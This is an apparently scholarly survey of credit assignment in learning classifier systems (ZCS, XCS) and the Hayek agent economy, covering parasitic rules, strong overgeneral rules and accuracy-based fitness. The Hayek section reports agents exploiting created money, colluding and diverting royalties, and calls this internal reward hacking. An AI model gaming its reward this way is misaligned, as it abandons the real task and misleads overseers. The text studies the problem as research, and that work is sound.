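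A hierarchy could greatly reduce the time credit takes to reach early rules. Suppose a task needs 64 actions and every rule bids a tenth of its strength. In a single chain, the first rule would take about 640 episodes to get halfway to its settled strength. If the actions are instead arranged in three levels, with four steps at each level, no chain has more than four links. Even if credit has to pass through all three levels in turn, the first action is only about 12 credit transfers from the reward and gets halfway in under 120 episodes. Weiß (1994) later developed another hierarchical method in *Hierarchical Chunking in Classifier Systems* and tested it against both the bucket brigade and profit sharing.

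Faster payments would shorten the period in which useful and useless rules look alike, but they wouldn't change the balances on which the rules eventually settle. Adding a useless intermediate rule to a four-step module makes it a five-step module, and the added rule still collects as much credit as its neighbours.

Another approach is to link rules permanently into groups called corporations. The links keep a group's members together during breeding, and they can also let a group that has won control keep it for several steps. Keeping control would shut out a middleman completely. If A, B and C are one corporation, the program holds no auction between B's action and C's, so D cannot buy from B and sell to C.

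The two effects of linking matter differently. *Symbiogenesis in learning classifier systems* found that linking rules alone gave no benefit, and then added temporal encapsulation, which keeps a group in control over time. Tomlinson and Bull (2002), in *An accuracy based corporate classifier system*, report that linking rules had helped a ZCS-based system on a certain class of problems, and that similar links had similar benefits in XCS, a system that breeds rules by the accuracy of their predictions.

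Those benefits may have come from memory rather than from suppressing parasites. Tomlinson and Bull wanted the links for tasks in which the current input doesn't reveal everything the learner needs to know. A group that stays in control for several steps carries information about where it is in a sequence, like the walker who remembers passing the first traffic light. That alone could improve performance in a population without parasites. Linking also protects any useless rule that gets into a successful group, because the rule then reproduces with the group and no longer has to sell anything.

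The more drastic option is to stop using individual rules' credit to decide which rules to breed. In *Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*, Kenneth De Jong contrasts Holland's approach with one that he and his students developed at the University of Pittsburgh, where each member of the population is a complete set of rules and the genetic algorithm compares whole sets. If D's interference cuts the reward from 20 to 16, the set that contains D scores 16 and loses to the set without it, however much credit D collects. A middleman that doesn't reduce the reward would still survive, because both sets score 20. De Jong describes a bonus for keeping rule sets small while maintaining performance, which would break the tie in favor of the set without the middleman.

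The drawback of breeding whole rule sets is that the learner has to try out many of them, including bad ones. According to De Jong, the prevailing view at the time was that whole-set breeding suited offline learning, and that Holland's approach suited a system already at work, where sudden large changes in behaviour would be unacceptable.

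## Does judging rules by accuracy instead of strength remove the problem?

Continuing to breed single rules but selecting them differently is a less drastic change than breeding whole rule sets. In 1995, a year after ZCS, Stewart Wilson published XCS, a classifier system that breeds rules by how accurately they predict their payoff, not by how large the payoff is. This accuracy-based fitness was meant to fix a failure that can't be detected by checking that the accounts balance, in which a rule earns credit for a good action in one state and that credit gets it chosen in another state where the action is bad.

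### Right in one state, wrong in another

Suppose a learner visits two states, x and y, equally often. Rule G matches both states and always recommends action 1, which earns 1,000 in x and nothing in y. In y, the right choice is action 2, which earns 300, and rule S recommends it. Each time a rule acts, it loses a fifth of its strength and gains a fifth of the reward, as in ZCS.

If G alternates between acting in x and acting in y, its strength settles near 500, rising to about 556 after each visit to x and falling to about 444 after each visit to y. S's strength can never exceed 300. If the strongest rule always acts, G acts in y every time, and the learner averages 500 per visit instead of the 650 it could average.

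G is a strong overgeneral rule, meaning that it applies too widely, acts wrongly in some states, and stays strong because of the credit it earns in others. The ledger balances throughout, with G receiving 200 from outside and giving up 200 over two visits. Unlike a parasitic rule, G is useful in x and takes nothing from another rule's account. S loses only the chance to act, so a veto over transfers wouldn't protect it.

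Picking rules at random in proportion to strength helps less than one might expect. G then acts less often in y, so a larger share of its actions are in x, where it earns 1,000. Its strength settles at 600 instead of 500, and it still wins two out of three auctions in y. R6 in Grefenstette's experiment was the same kind of rule, because it earned 1,000 on one path and nothing on the other.

### Which payoffs make such rules strong

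Let G take a fraction $p$ of its actions in states where it is right and earns $a$, and the rest in states where it is wrong and earns $b$. If the right action in those other states earns $c$, G is stronger than the correct specialist there when

$$pa + (1-p)b > c.$$

If the right action earns the same reward in every state, then $a = c$. Since $b$ is smaller, the left side is always below $c$, and G loses. Raising the reward for action 2 in y from 300 to 1,000 would be enough to make G lose. Strong overgeneral rules can therefore arise only when the reward for the right action differs between states.

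Kovacs (2001), in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, calls strong overgeneral rules the Achilles' heel of traditional classifier systems and works out the minimal conditions for them. Kovacs shows that these rules depend on the reward function and gives some indication of which reward functions avoid them. In a one-step task, a designer who knows the right answers can avoid them by giving every right answer the same reward.

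That option is unavailable in most multi-step tasks. *Strength or Accuracy?* (Kovacs, 2000) shows that action values are biased in any non-trivial multi-step task, even if the environment gives a reward only at the end. With a final reward of 1,000 and ZCS's discount factor of 0.71, the right actions are worth 1,000, 710, 504, 358 and 254, counting back from the goal. A rule that is right at the last step and wrong at an earlier one averages at least 500 if it acts equally often at both. If the earlier step is the fourth-to-last or any before it, that average is higher than the value of the correct rule there.

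Removing the discount would eliminate this bias, since every rule in an undiscounted chain settles at the same strength. But it would also eliminate the penalty for wasting time. If a rule sends the learner into a wall, the learner stays where it was, and the next rule to act would still pass that rule full credit, as C did with the useless middleman.

### Sudden collapses in a simple corridor

Cliff and Ross came across these rules while testing a version of ZCS with a small memory. In some mazes, a population that had learned to move almost perfectly would suddenly perform as badly as an untrained one. They suspected the memory was the cause, so they designed a maze that ordinary ZCS should solve easily, as a control.

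The maze, Woods14, is a winding corridor of 18 cells with food at one end and trees on all sides. A simulated animal starts in a random cell and sees the eight cells around it. Every cell looks different, and in each one only one of the eight possible moves leads towards the food. ZCS couldn't learn the maze reliably even without the memory.

Cliff and Ross then shortened the corridor to find the length at which the problems began. With 6 cells, ZCS learned well. With 9, its performance dropped for short periods, and with 10, one of these lapses brought the ten-run average close to the untrained level. Beyond 11 cells, performance during the worst lapses was below that of a random walk. In one run with 13 cells, a population that had been performing nearly perfectly did worse than a random walk for about 500 consecutive trials.

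They found two causes. One, which they call greedy classifier creation, is that rules for cells near the food crowd out the rest. In a corridor of 14 cells, a well-trained animal passes through the nearest cell on every trial but the farthest on only one in 14. Discounting also gives rules at the near end about 85 times as much reward as those at the far end. Strong rules near the food breed often, and because the population is limited to 400 rules, their offspring replace weak rules for distant cells.

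When the last rule for a distant cell disappears, the program creates a new one with a random action, which is wrong seven times out of eight. Wrong rules disappear slowly. If a rule sends the animal toward a tree that blocks it, the animal stays put and the same rule acts again, so the rule gets back the strength it gave up, less the discount. With the usual settings, it loses only 5.8% of its strength per attempt. The program creates another rule only when the strength of the matching rules falls below half the population average, which takes about 12 attempts for a new rule that starts at the average.

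This explains one bad trial but not a run of 500 bad trials. To finish a trial, the animal has to find the right move in every cell it passes through, so the next trial should be easier. Cliff and Ross think the collapses last mainly because of the other cause, overgeneral rules, which recommend the same action in cells where it is right and cells where it is wrong.

Every cell in Woods14 looks different, but the differences are small. The second and seventh cells from the food differ only in what lies to the north and north-west. A rule that ignores those two neighbours matches both cells, but the right move is south in one and north in the other. Such a rule can grow strong near the food and then determine the move in the distant cell. If it has ten times the average strength when it first applies there, and no competing rule, the program will move into a tree about 50 times before trying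 anything else.

They demonstrated this by training ZCS for 5,000 trials on only the four cells nearest the food and then examining its recommendations for all 18. It should not have favored any move in the other 14, but it strongly recommended wrong moves in eight of them and, by luck, a right one in the farthest cell. Similar collapses happened when the animal moved freely across an open plane, so the grid did not cause them.

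The payment rule Cliff and Ross used can create credit, but that doesn't seem to have caused the collapses. Bull and Hurst's version takes every payment from the rules that act, and they also found that ZCS failed in Woods14 with the same settings.

### How XCS scores a rule

XCS replaces strength with several numbers. A rule's prediction $p$ estimates the payoff of its action, and its error $\varepsilon$ records how far off the prediction usually is. When a group of rules acts together, XCS calculates a target $P$ from the reward $r$ and the best forecast $Q$ for the next state $s'$, and each rule in the group moves towards it:

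$$P = r + \gamma \max_a Q(s',a), \qquad p \leftarrow p + \beta(P-p), \qquad \varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \beta(|P-p| - \varepsilon).$$

The learning rate $\beta$ is usually 0.2. XCS then turns the error into an accuracy $\kappa$. Any error below a tolerance $\varepsilon_0$ counts as perfect, and accuracy falls steeply above it:

$$\kappa = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \varepsilon < \varepsilon_0, \\ \alpha(\varepsilon/\varepsilon_0)^{-\nu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

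*Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, by Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown, traces three successive versions of Wilson's formula. The settings here are a scale $\alpha$ of 0.1, an exponent $\nu$ of 5, and a tolerance of 1% of the reward, which is 10 for a reward of 1,000. These settings are common, and Drugowitsch and Barry (2005) also use them in *XCS with Eligibility Traces*.

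Rule G receives either 1,000 or 0, so its prediction of 500 is always off by 500. Its accuracy is $0.1 \times 50^{-5}$, or about 3 in 10 billion. The table compares it with three rules that each match one state.

| Rule | Prediction | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| G: action 1 in x or y | 500 | 500 | 0.00000000032 |
| Action 1 in x | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 1 in y | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S: action 2 in y | 300 | 0 | 1 |

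XCS next divides each rule's accuracy by the total accuracy of the group that acted to get its relative accuracy, then moves the rule's fitness a fifth of the way towards that value each time. G shares a group with the accurate rule for action 1 whether the learner is in x or y, so G's fitness drops almost to zero.

Relative accuracy compares a rule only with its rivals, so G would have a relative accuracy of 1 if it were alone. If a rival had an error of 400 to G's 500, the rival would get about three quarters of the total, because the exponent magnifies small differences. Breeding can therefore improve rules gradually, without having to produce a perfect specialist in one step.

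The program picks parents from the group of rules that acted, and is more likely to choose fitter ones, but it deletes rules from the whole population. A group can breed only after enough time has passed since it last bred, so rules for frequently visited states don't breed much more often than rules for rarely visited ones. This deals with part of the crowding that Cliff and Ross observed.

To choose an action, XCS averages the predictions of the matching rules for each action, weighted by fitness:

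$$Q(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i F_i\,p_i}{\sum_i F_i}.$$

In y, the forecast is about 0 for action 1 and 300 for action 2. When the learner isn't exploring, it takes action 2 and gets the 300 it had been missing because of G.

### No money and no ledger

XCS drops the credit economy. Its rules predict reward and don't transfer credit to one another. If the best forecast in y is 300, a rule that leads there without any immediate reward learns to predict 213, which is 300 times the discount factor of 0.71. No other rule's prediction falls by 213 as a result. The sum of all predictions means little, since copying every rule would double it without changing what the learner does.

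The nearest thing to a fixed budget is relative accuracy, which always adds up to 1 within a group of rules that acts. This total is the same wherever the group is and doesn't depend on the reward, so large payoffs don't let rules next to the food outbreed rules at the far end of the corridor.

Kovacs, in *Two Views of Classifier Systems*, points out that XCS also separates the genetic algorithm from the choice of actions, whereas strength guided both in older systems. In XCS, a rule's prediction of 500 helps its action win but doesn't help the rule breed. Higher fitness helps the rule breed and gives its prediction more weight, without raising the prediction itself.

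### Comparisons with strength-based systems

XCS differs from ZCS in many ways besides accuracy, so comparing the two doesn't show which change mattered. Kovacs therefore built SB–XCS, which bases fitness on strength but is otherwise as close to XCS as possible. In *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, Kovacs (2004) finds that strong overgeneral rules are fit in SB–XCS but not in XCS. Breeding within groups does not by itself remove these rules, so the difference comes from how each system defines fitness.

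The two systems also learn different things. XCS tends to build a complete map, with a forecast for every action in every state. SB–XCS tends to keep rules only for the actions that earn the most reward, which takes less memory. A complete map is probably better for tasks with several steps, but it's less clear which is better for tasks with only one.

Good scores on small test problems are weak evidence that either kind of fitness guides breeding well. In *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search*, Kovacs and Kerber stopped the genetic algorithm from adding rules, leaving only the initial random ones. The system could still classify small Boolean functions with high accuracy, because these functions need few rules and a random population is likely to contain enough of them.

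The best case for judging rules by strength comes from Bull and Hurst, who object that Kovacs's 2000 comparison left out fitness sharing. Under fitness sharing, rules that act together divide the reward instead of each receiving all of it. ZCS already does this, and Bull and Hurst studied it in a simplified model with two inputs and two actions. Action 1 always gave a reward of 1,000, while action 0 gave 3,000 for one input and 8 for the other. A general rule that chose action 0 for both inputs averaged 1,504, so it looked better than the correct rule for the second input, which received only 1,000 for choosing action 1.

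When each acting rule received the full payoff, the population converged on a single kind of rule, which earned the 3,000 and didn't match the second input. When the rules divided the payoff, the population kept correct rules for both inputs, and the overgeneral rule didn't take over.

When rules share a reward, a larger reward supports more rules instead of stronger ones, because each added rule reduces the others' shares. Suppose ten rules act in x, where the reward is 1,000, and three specialists act in y, where it is 300. Each rule receives 100. If G is one of the ten, it also receives 100 in x but nothing in y, so its strength stays below that of every specialist in y.

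This is evidence for conserving credit, because giving every rule the full reward would create credit and dividing the reward does not. But credit is also conserved in the original example, where G wins because there is only one rule of each kind. Conservation helps here only after breeding has adjusted the number of rules in each state.

The outcome also depends on the payoffs and the learning rate. When Bull and Hurst raised one payoff from 8 to 800, the overgeneral rule was nearly as good as the correct one for the second input. A version of the model that updates strength gradually kept the overgeneral rule under control with a learning rate of 0.2, but not with 0.8. In the real mazes, however, 0.8 worked better than the usual 0.2.

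With that rate and 800 rules instead of 400, ZCS took about 20 steps to reach the food in the full Woods14 while it was still breeding rules and choosing actions partly at random. The best possible average is 9.5 steps. When Bull and Hurst switched off breeding and had ZCS always take the action with the greatest total strength, it performed optimally. Starting with many more wildcards in the rules made little difference. They conclude that bad settings caused the failures, not overgeneral rules as such, though they leave open how hard ZCS is to tune in general.

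### What accuracy costs

XCS keeps rules that accurately predict low reward. The rule for action 1 in y always correctly predicts a reward of zero, so it has an accuracy of 1. Woods14 has 144 combinations of cell and move, and only 18 are right. General rules can cover several combinations at once, but XCS still uses much of its memory for moves it should never make.

Those rules can be useful if the task changes. When Bull and Hurst switched the payoffs in their model so that the best rule for one input was one ZCS had almost eliminated, ZCS took about 5,000 rounds of breeding to recover. When the rules it needed were already common, it took about 500. Bull and Hurst argue that XCS would have recovered quickly in the first case, because it would only have had to update two predictions. They argue it would have had no significant advantage in the second, because it would have had to break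 up a general rule that was no longer correct.

Long chains remain hard for XCS too. Bull and Hurst cite Pier Luca Lanzi's experiment, in which XCS took around 250 steps to reach the food in Woods14, even with adjusted settings. It reached the optimum only after Lanzi added an operation that made inaccurate rules more specific. Long chains are hard partly because XCS rarely visits some states. Bull and Hurst also cite Alwyn Barry, who found that discounting makes payoffs early in a chain so small that XCS has difficulty distinguishing accurate rules from inaccurate ones.

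The tolerance can let this happen. With a reward of 1,000, the right move is worth about 32.6 in the eleventh cell from the food and 23.1 in the twelfth. Walking into a tree in the twelfth is worth 16.4, because the animal can still make the right move next. Suppose one rule makes the right move in the eleventh cell and hits a tree in the twelfth. It predicts the average, 24.5, and is off by about 8 each time. This error is below the tolerance of 10, so XCS treats the rule as perfectly accurate, even though it is another strong overgeneral. If the rule dominates the forecast in the twelfth cell, XCS values hitting the tree at 24.5, higher than the 23.1 for the right move.

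With a tolerance of 1, this problem would appear only in the last cell of the corridor. Drugowitsch and Barry report that a later version of XCS did find the best predictions in Woods14, using a low tolerance, random starting positions and a different way of updating predictions. But a low tolerance makes XCS less able to handle ordinary randomness in rewards.

### Forecasts that learn from forecasts

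Except at the end of a task, the target for a prediction includes another prediction. If G is still dominant in y and forecasts 500, a rule that leads to y learns to predict 355 instead of 213. In an economy, the extra 142 would come out of G's account. G could keep paying it for as long as it kept earning in x, so an economy can make the same mistake, but the mistake would reduce G's balance. In XCS, the mistake takes nothing from G, and the error disappears only when better rules replace G's forecast.

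Drugowitsch and Barry saw this while trying to speed up learning. They used a chain of seven steps with a reward of 1 at the end, where each wrong move led to a short detour. XCS normally corrects only the rules that acted just before. They added eligibility traces, which record earlier actions so that each correction can reach the whole chain at once.

With the 21 ideal rules supplied and breeding turned off, the traces sped up learning as expected. When XCS had to find its own rules, the traces helped at first but then made it perform worse than ordinary XCS. In one early trial, a single general rule covered two states where its action was worth different amounts, so its prediction was too high in one of them. The traces passed the downward correction to all the earlier states, which made six of seven predictions worse. For some of the first states in the chain, predictions rose to double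 their correct value in early training.

The traces worked better when Drugowitsch and Barry used fewer wildcards, because this produced fewer overgeneral rules. But with too few wildcards, XCS can get stuck creating narrow rules and deleting them before they learn anything. Drugowitsch and Barry concluded that the traces weren't worth the effort.

### Can a rule profit from being predictable?

Selecting rules by accuracy favors those with predictable payoffs, whether or not they are useful. A rule could therefore gain fitness by steering the learner into states where payoffs never vary. XCS mostly avoids this because a rule competes for fitness only with rules that recommended the same action at the same moment. These rules all lead to the same state and receive the same target, so steering gives none of them an advantage. If the unvarying states yield no reward, the rules' predictions will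 also be close to zero, and the learner will avoid those states when it isn't exploring.

A rule can still gain from which states it matches. Kovacs shows how to design overgeneral rules that are fit in XCS by making payoffs vary more in some states than in others, and concludes that each system has its own weakness. Such a rule can mislead the learner, as a small example shows.

Suppose that in state u, action 1 yields a reward of 0 or 1,000 with equal chance, averaging 500. In state v, it always yields 600. A specialist rule for u predicts 500 and is always off by 500. A general rule that applies equally often in both states predicts 550. Its error averages 500 in u but is only 50 in v, so its overall error is 275. In u, XCS therefore assigns the general rule about 20 times the accuracy of the specialist, although the specialist predicts the average reward there correctly.

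In v, a specialist with no error leaves the general rule with almost no relative accuracy, but the general rule's fitness still averages about 0.48 over the two states. The specialist for u has a fitness of about 0.05. The forecast for action 1 in u therefore settles around 545. If action 2 in u always gives a reward of 530, the learner will choose action 1 and receive 30 less on average each time than action 2 would have given.

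The general rule gains its influence in u from the steady payoffs in v, much as G's income from x let it take over y. This system has no credit to conserve, but a single number still combines a rule's record from two states. The damage is smaller because the forecast is off by only 45, while G had a strength of 500 in y for an action worth nothing.

Despite these weaknesses, accuracy became the usual standard. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, describes using accuracy to guide the search for rules as the defining feature of modern classifier systems. Later research has extended XCS well beyond mazes. XCSF, one of its most developed descendants, predicts continuous quantities. SupRB, a newer system, gives designers more direct control over the number and generality of rules. In a comparison across a range of datasets, SupRB predicted about as well as XCSF and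 produced more compact sets of rules.

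## What happened when conservation was enforced and then broken?

XCS dropped the credit economy. Over the same years Eric Baum, later joined by Igor Durdanovic at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, kept the economy and tightened its rules. Their learner, the Hayek machine (named after the economist Friedrich Hayek), conserves credit, gives everything an owner, and can solve problems that need hundreds of agents to act in turn. They also ran versions with one of the rules broken, so their work tests conservation more directly than any of the systems described so far.

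### One agent owns the world

Hayek is a population of small programs, called agents, each with its own wealth. It works on one problem at a time, in a series of auctions. In each auction, every agent runs its program on a simulated copy of the current position and returns a number that serves as its estimate of the resulting position's value. The agent bids this number, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, carries out its actions on the real problem and becomes the owner of the world. It keeps any reward that arrives and receives the next winner's payment. The first winner on each problem has no predecessor, so its bid leaves the economy.

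Only the agent that owns the world can act or collect reward. This prevents the tragedy of the commons, in which agents take a share of the reward just by being active when it arrives. The owner can also keep the world by making the highest bid again, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

The right to refuse is limited because bids can't exceed wealth. Suppose an agent with 40 credits buys the world for 35 and has 5 left. Any agent that bids 6 can now take the world away, even if the owner's next step would have earned 40. Agents with larger savings don't have this problem.

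New agents start with a fixed capital equal to the largest reward in the run, which is enough for any sensible bid. After each problem, Hayek removes agents whose wealth has fallen below their starting capital. A newcomer that loses money on its first purchase is therefore removed after that problem, while an agent with savings can survive many losses. Every agent also pays a tiny tax for each instruction it executes, which puts slow programs at a disadvantage.

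### Five auctions on a Rush Hour puzzle

Rush Hour is a commercial puzzle in which the player slides cars back and forth on a six-by-six grid until a marked car can get out. Baum and Durdanovic published the winning bids for one solution of puzzle 20, which carried a reward of 13. Agents A1052, A1011 and A1006 won the first three auctions in that order, and A1198 won the last two. The gains below leave out the computing tax and the creators' share of profit.

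| Agent | Paid | Received | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.749 to the world | 7.369 from A1011 | 0.620 |
| A1011 | 7.369 to A1052 | 9.208 from A1006 | 1.839 |
| A1006 | 9.208 to A1011 | 13.741 from A1198 | 4.533 |
| A1198 | 13.741 to A1006, then 13.853 to itself | 13.853 from itself, then the reward of 13 | −0.741 |
| Total | 50.920 | 57.171 | 6.251 |

The total gain of 6.251 is the reward of 13 minus the 6.749 that A1052 paid to the world. In the fifth auction, A1198 used the owner's right to refuse. It outbid every rival with 13.853, paid itself, and finished the puzzle.

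The bids doubled between the first auction and the last, because agents had learned to recognise positions close to a solution. On puzzles that Hayek fails to solve, the bids stay low throughout. The price of a position therefore gives agents information about future reward, even though no one tells them how far they are from the goal.

A1198 paid too much and lost 0.741, but it could afford the loss because it was making money on other puzzles. Its wealth reflects its average result over many problems, just as the strength of a rule does in a classifier system.

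### Why a newcomer should have to earn its money

Baum argues that conservation, ownership and voluntary trade together let a newcomer profit only by increasing the reward from the world. In Hayek, the owner has no reason to sell the world for less than it is worth to the owner, and the next buyer has no reason to pay more than the new position is worth.

The argument assumes that agents accept only profitable trades, but Hayek does not check that they do. The first agents are random programs that bid whatever their code returns. Hayek removes agents that lose on average, but as A1198 shows, the survivors can keep making bad trades.

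The argument also requires competitive prices, but a copy could have profited at the Rush Hour prices. If a copy of A1006 had bid 9.5 for the same position, the world would still have paid 13, but A1006 would have lost its gain of 4.533. The copy would have gained 4.241 of that, and A1011 would have gained the other 0.292.

Baum set out the argument in a 1998 paper. A 2007 blog post about that paper by a discussion group, Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence*, quotes an abstract that compares the result with the First Theorem of Welfare Economics. According to that theorem, once a perfectly competitive market has settled, nobody can gain without somebody else losing, provided that people affect one another only through trade. Hayek comes close to meeting this condition because only the owner can change the world and bears the resulting change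 in its selling price.

### Paying the creators of successful agents

In the simpler version of Hayek, an agent whose wealth exceeds ten times the starting capital creates a child, a mutated copy of itself, in each auction. The parent provides the child's capital and receives a tenth of its profits plus a small fixed sum. Suppose the starting capital is 200 and the child loses 60 on its first problem. Hayek removes the child and returns the remaining 140 to the parent. The other 60 went to whichever agent sold the child the world.

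In Holland's scheme, a useless rule could survive on payments from new rules, which spent their starting strength on it. In Hayek, the parent agent pays for each new agent it creates, so a parent that keeps producing bad ones soon has too little money to create more.

The program makes every rich agent invest in children, though, so the investment isn't really voluntary. If a parent loses 60 on each of nine children, its one-tenth share of the tenth child's profit covers the loss only if that profit reaches 5,400. Baum and Durdanovic found that performance changed little when they set the share anywhere between zero and a quarter. The profit share therefore can't have been essential in this version, since parents with a share of zero get almost nothing back from a successful child. Creating children then works much like a wealth tax that funds experiments.

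A more elaborate version separates agents that solve problems from creation agents, which write other agents. Creation agents never bid and receive their credit through royalties. In the published pseudocode, half of each royalty goes to the agent's creator, half of the rest to that creator's own creator, and so on, with the first creator in the line receiving whatever remains. If A1006 had three generations of creators behind it, they would receive 0.227, 0.113 and 0.113 from its gain of 4.533. These shares add up to the full royalty, a tenth of the gain, so royalties conserve credit too.

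Royalties can also be diverted. A creation agent could copy a profitable solver, have the copy bid slightly more, and collect the royalties that used to go to the original's creator. Hayek therefore splits the royalty on a modified agent equally between its creator and those who hold rights in the original. Baum and Durdanovic had the impression that this worked slightly better than giving creators everything, but they don't claim a significant difference. The system, not the agents, records who created what, so no agent can list itself as the creator of another's work, as Eurisko's H59 did.

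Creation agents did learn something. After a week of running, Hayek did 30% to 50% better with them than in a control run that replaced each agent they wrote with a random mutation. But matching and rewriting code took so much computing time that the elaborate version did no better than the simple one.

### What the economy learned

The main test was Blocks World, a stacking problem with a template of coloured blocks and three other stacks. The learner must rebuild the template on one of these stacks, moving one block at a time, and then declare that it is done. It receives a reward equal to the template's height if the copy is right, and nothing otherwise.

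The best run solved almost 90% of problems with templates 200 blocks high and almost all problems with goals of 100 blocks. These solutions needed hundreds of agents to act in sequence, each taking tens of actions, with no reward until the end. An earlier version, described in Baum's *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), had solved Blocks World problems of any size, but only with extra rewards along the way.

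The population behind these results had about 1,000 agents, nearly all of them "stackers". Each stacker tried a different way of shuffling blocks and bid roughly in proportion to how many blocks would be correct afterward. The auction picked the stacker that made the most progress. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks at the start, and "closers" declared the copy finished.

Hayek's agents had help from a hand-written function, NumCorrect, which they could call to count the correct blocks at the bottom of the copy. Without it, Hayek developed an approximate count of its own and solved goals of about 50 blocks. Adding an instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code let it discover the exact count, but the resulting programs ran so slowly that it had reached goals of only 20 blocks after a week.

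Other methods did much worse, even with NumCorrect and an easier version of the task that told the learner when it had finished. A neural network trained by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each forecast towards the next one, reached eight blocks with NumCorrect and four without. Genetic programming solved at best 80% of four-block problems and 30% of five-block ones.

On Rubik's cube, one run solved 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30. Runs that started from thoroughly scrambled cubes got about halfway and then stopped improving. On Rush Hour, Hayek solved 15 of the 40 puzzles across its runs, and nine at once in the best run. Genetic programming never solved a full puzzle, even when trained on only the first.

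### Breaking one rule at a time

Baum and Durdanovic describe four ways the economy failed. They caused three of the failures by deliberately changing its rules, and programming errors caused the other.

| Change | Does every trade and tax still balance? | Can the owner refuse to sell? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agents receive money from outside | No | Yes | Cooperation disappears |
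| Bugs create money | No | Yes | Cooperation disappears |
| Much higher computing tax | Yes | Yes | Agents become essentially random |
| Winner drawn at random in proportion to bids | Yes | No | Never more than six blocks |

They report that in both cases where money was created, the system immediately learned to exploit the new source and stopped solving problems. They don't say which trick the agents found, but the rules allow a simple one. Suppose each new agent receives 200 from outside, and its parent owns the world. The child buys the world for 200, does nothing useful and disappears. The parent is 200 richer, which is as much as it could earn by solving the largest Blocks World problem. If the parent has to provide the child's capital, the trick earns nothing because the parent only gets its own 200 back.

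The same accounting applies to groups of any size. Qi and colleagues point out that when agents collude, their payments to one another cancel, so the group's wealth changes only through outside reward, sales to outsiders, and payments to outsiders or the house. In the Rush Hour solution, A1011 and A1006 together bought at 7.369 and sold at 13.741, so they would have gained 6.372 whatever price they had agreed between themselves. A group that loses money to the outside eventually goes bankrupt, but one that breaks even can survive and may become a monopoly.

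The failure under high taxes is different, because a declared tax keeps the ledger balanced and so doesn't violate conservation. Baum and Durdanovic count it as broken conservation because money leaves the economy. The tax can exceed the reward. If 1,000 agents each execute 50 instructions in each of 100 auctions, they execute 5 million instructions in total. At the rate in the best runs, a millionth per instruction, they pay 5 in tax. At a hundred times that rate they pay 500, while the reward for a 100-block goal is only 100. The economy collapsed when the rate rose above about a hundred-thousandth.

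The runs with random draws also conserved credit. In these runs, Hayek chose each winner with a probability proportional to its bid, as ZCS does, and everything else stayed the same. It never got past six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube. So two of the four failures occurred in economies that conserved credit.

### How strong the evidence is

The runs in which money was created are the most relevant to internal reward hacking but also the least well documented. Baum and Durdanovic describe them in a few sentences and don't say how many there were, how much money was created, or how quickly performance fell. These accidents are convincing in one respect, because nobody was trying to produce that result and it happened more than once.

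Without more detail, it's hard to tell whether agents were seeking out the new money or whether selection had stopped working. Suppose a bug adds one point to every account after each problem. Agents that otherwise lose half a point per problem would then never go broke. Useless agents would accumulate and performance would fall, even if no agent had changed its behaviour to get the extra money. Both explanations are reasons to enforce conservation, but only the first involves reward hacking.

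Such bugs are easy to write. The paper's own pseudocode would create money if run as written. It updates both accounts at each sale, and after the problem ends it adds 90% of each seller's profit to an account that already includes it. In the Rush Hour example, A1011's gain of 1.839 would become 3.494, with another 0.184 going to its creators. This is probably an error in the write-up, since a program that did this should have failed like the others.

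The random draws are easier to interpret as a failure of property rights, as Baum and Durdanovic do. If the owner bids 30 to keep the world and a rival bids 10, the rival wins one time in four, and the owner must then sell for 10 what it values at 30. Agents therefore have less reason to reach valuable positions, and a middleman can buy cheaply and resell.

But random draws also make the learner choose badly, regardless of their effect on property rights. If each choice is right 99% of the time, a solution that takes six choices has all of them right 94% of the time, while one that takes 100 has all of them right only 37% of the time. These errors alone could make a system solve short problems and fail on long ones.

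With 1,000 stackers, the odds could be far worse than 99%. Suppose 50 blocks are correct, one stacker can raise this to 52, and the other 999 would leave it at 50. If bids are proportional to the number of correct blocks, the best stacker wins about one auction in 960. Later agents in Blocks World can sometimes undo a bad choice by moving the blocks again, but the learner has a limited number of actions.

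To separate the two explanations, one could train Hayek with random winners, then let the highest bidder always win and see whether the same agents solve longer problems. If they did, the random draws would have harmed the choices but not what the agents learned. Baum and Durdanovic don't report such a test, but ZCS did well in a similar one that Bull and Hurst ran in Woods14.

None of these experiments let agents change the accounts directly. Hayek's programs could look at blocks, move them, do arithmetic and, in some versions, write new agents, but they had no instruction for changing anyone's wealth. Unlike Eurisko, Hayek already prevented agents from editing the accounts, so its results show what conservation can do when that protection is in place.

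### Rebuilding Hayek with a memory

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version, Hayek4, in 2001. They found it hard to reproduce and wrote that making Hayek stable still seemed to be an art. Their version kept the main economic rules, including that parents pay for their children, but gave each agent a single rule and used a fixed reward of 100. They also adjusted agents' bids with temporal-difference learning to speed up convergence.

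Given five agents that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a complete solution to Blocks World, the system built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000. Progress was much slower when these agents could have children, even without mutation. New agents entered with a bid just above the highest existing one, so they always won and probably disrupted the solution. Starting from nothing, the system typically reached stacks of five blocks and got no further.

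That is close to the six-block limit Baum and Durdanovic saw with random winners, although here the highest bidder always won and parents paid for their children. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the systems used different programming languages and only Baum and Durdanovic's had NumCorrect. Still, an economy can stall at about this size for reasons other than broken property rights.

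Kwee and colleagues then gave Hayek one bit of memory that any agent could set when it owned the world. They tested it in a small maze with two identical-looking junctions, where the correct move was east at one and west at the other. To tell them apart, the system had to record which side it had started from. It learned to do so after about 1,000 attempts, and its population shrank from a peak of more than 1,000 agents to eight.

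All eight agents ended up bidding 100, the full reward. Each paid 100 for the world and received 100 for it, so the agents that set the memory earned as much as those that moved. A market should reward early steps this way when their benefit appears only later.

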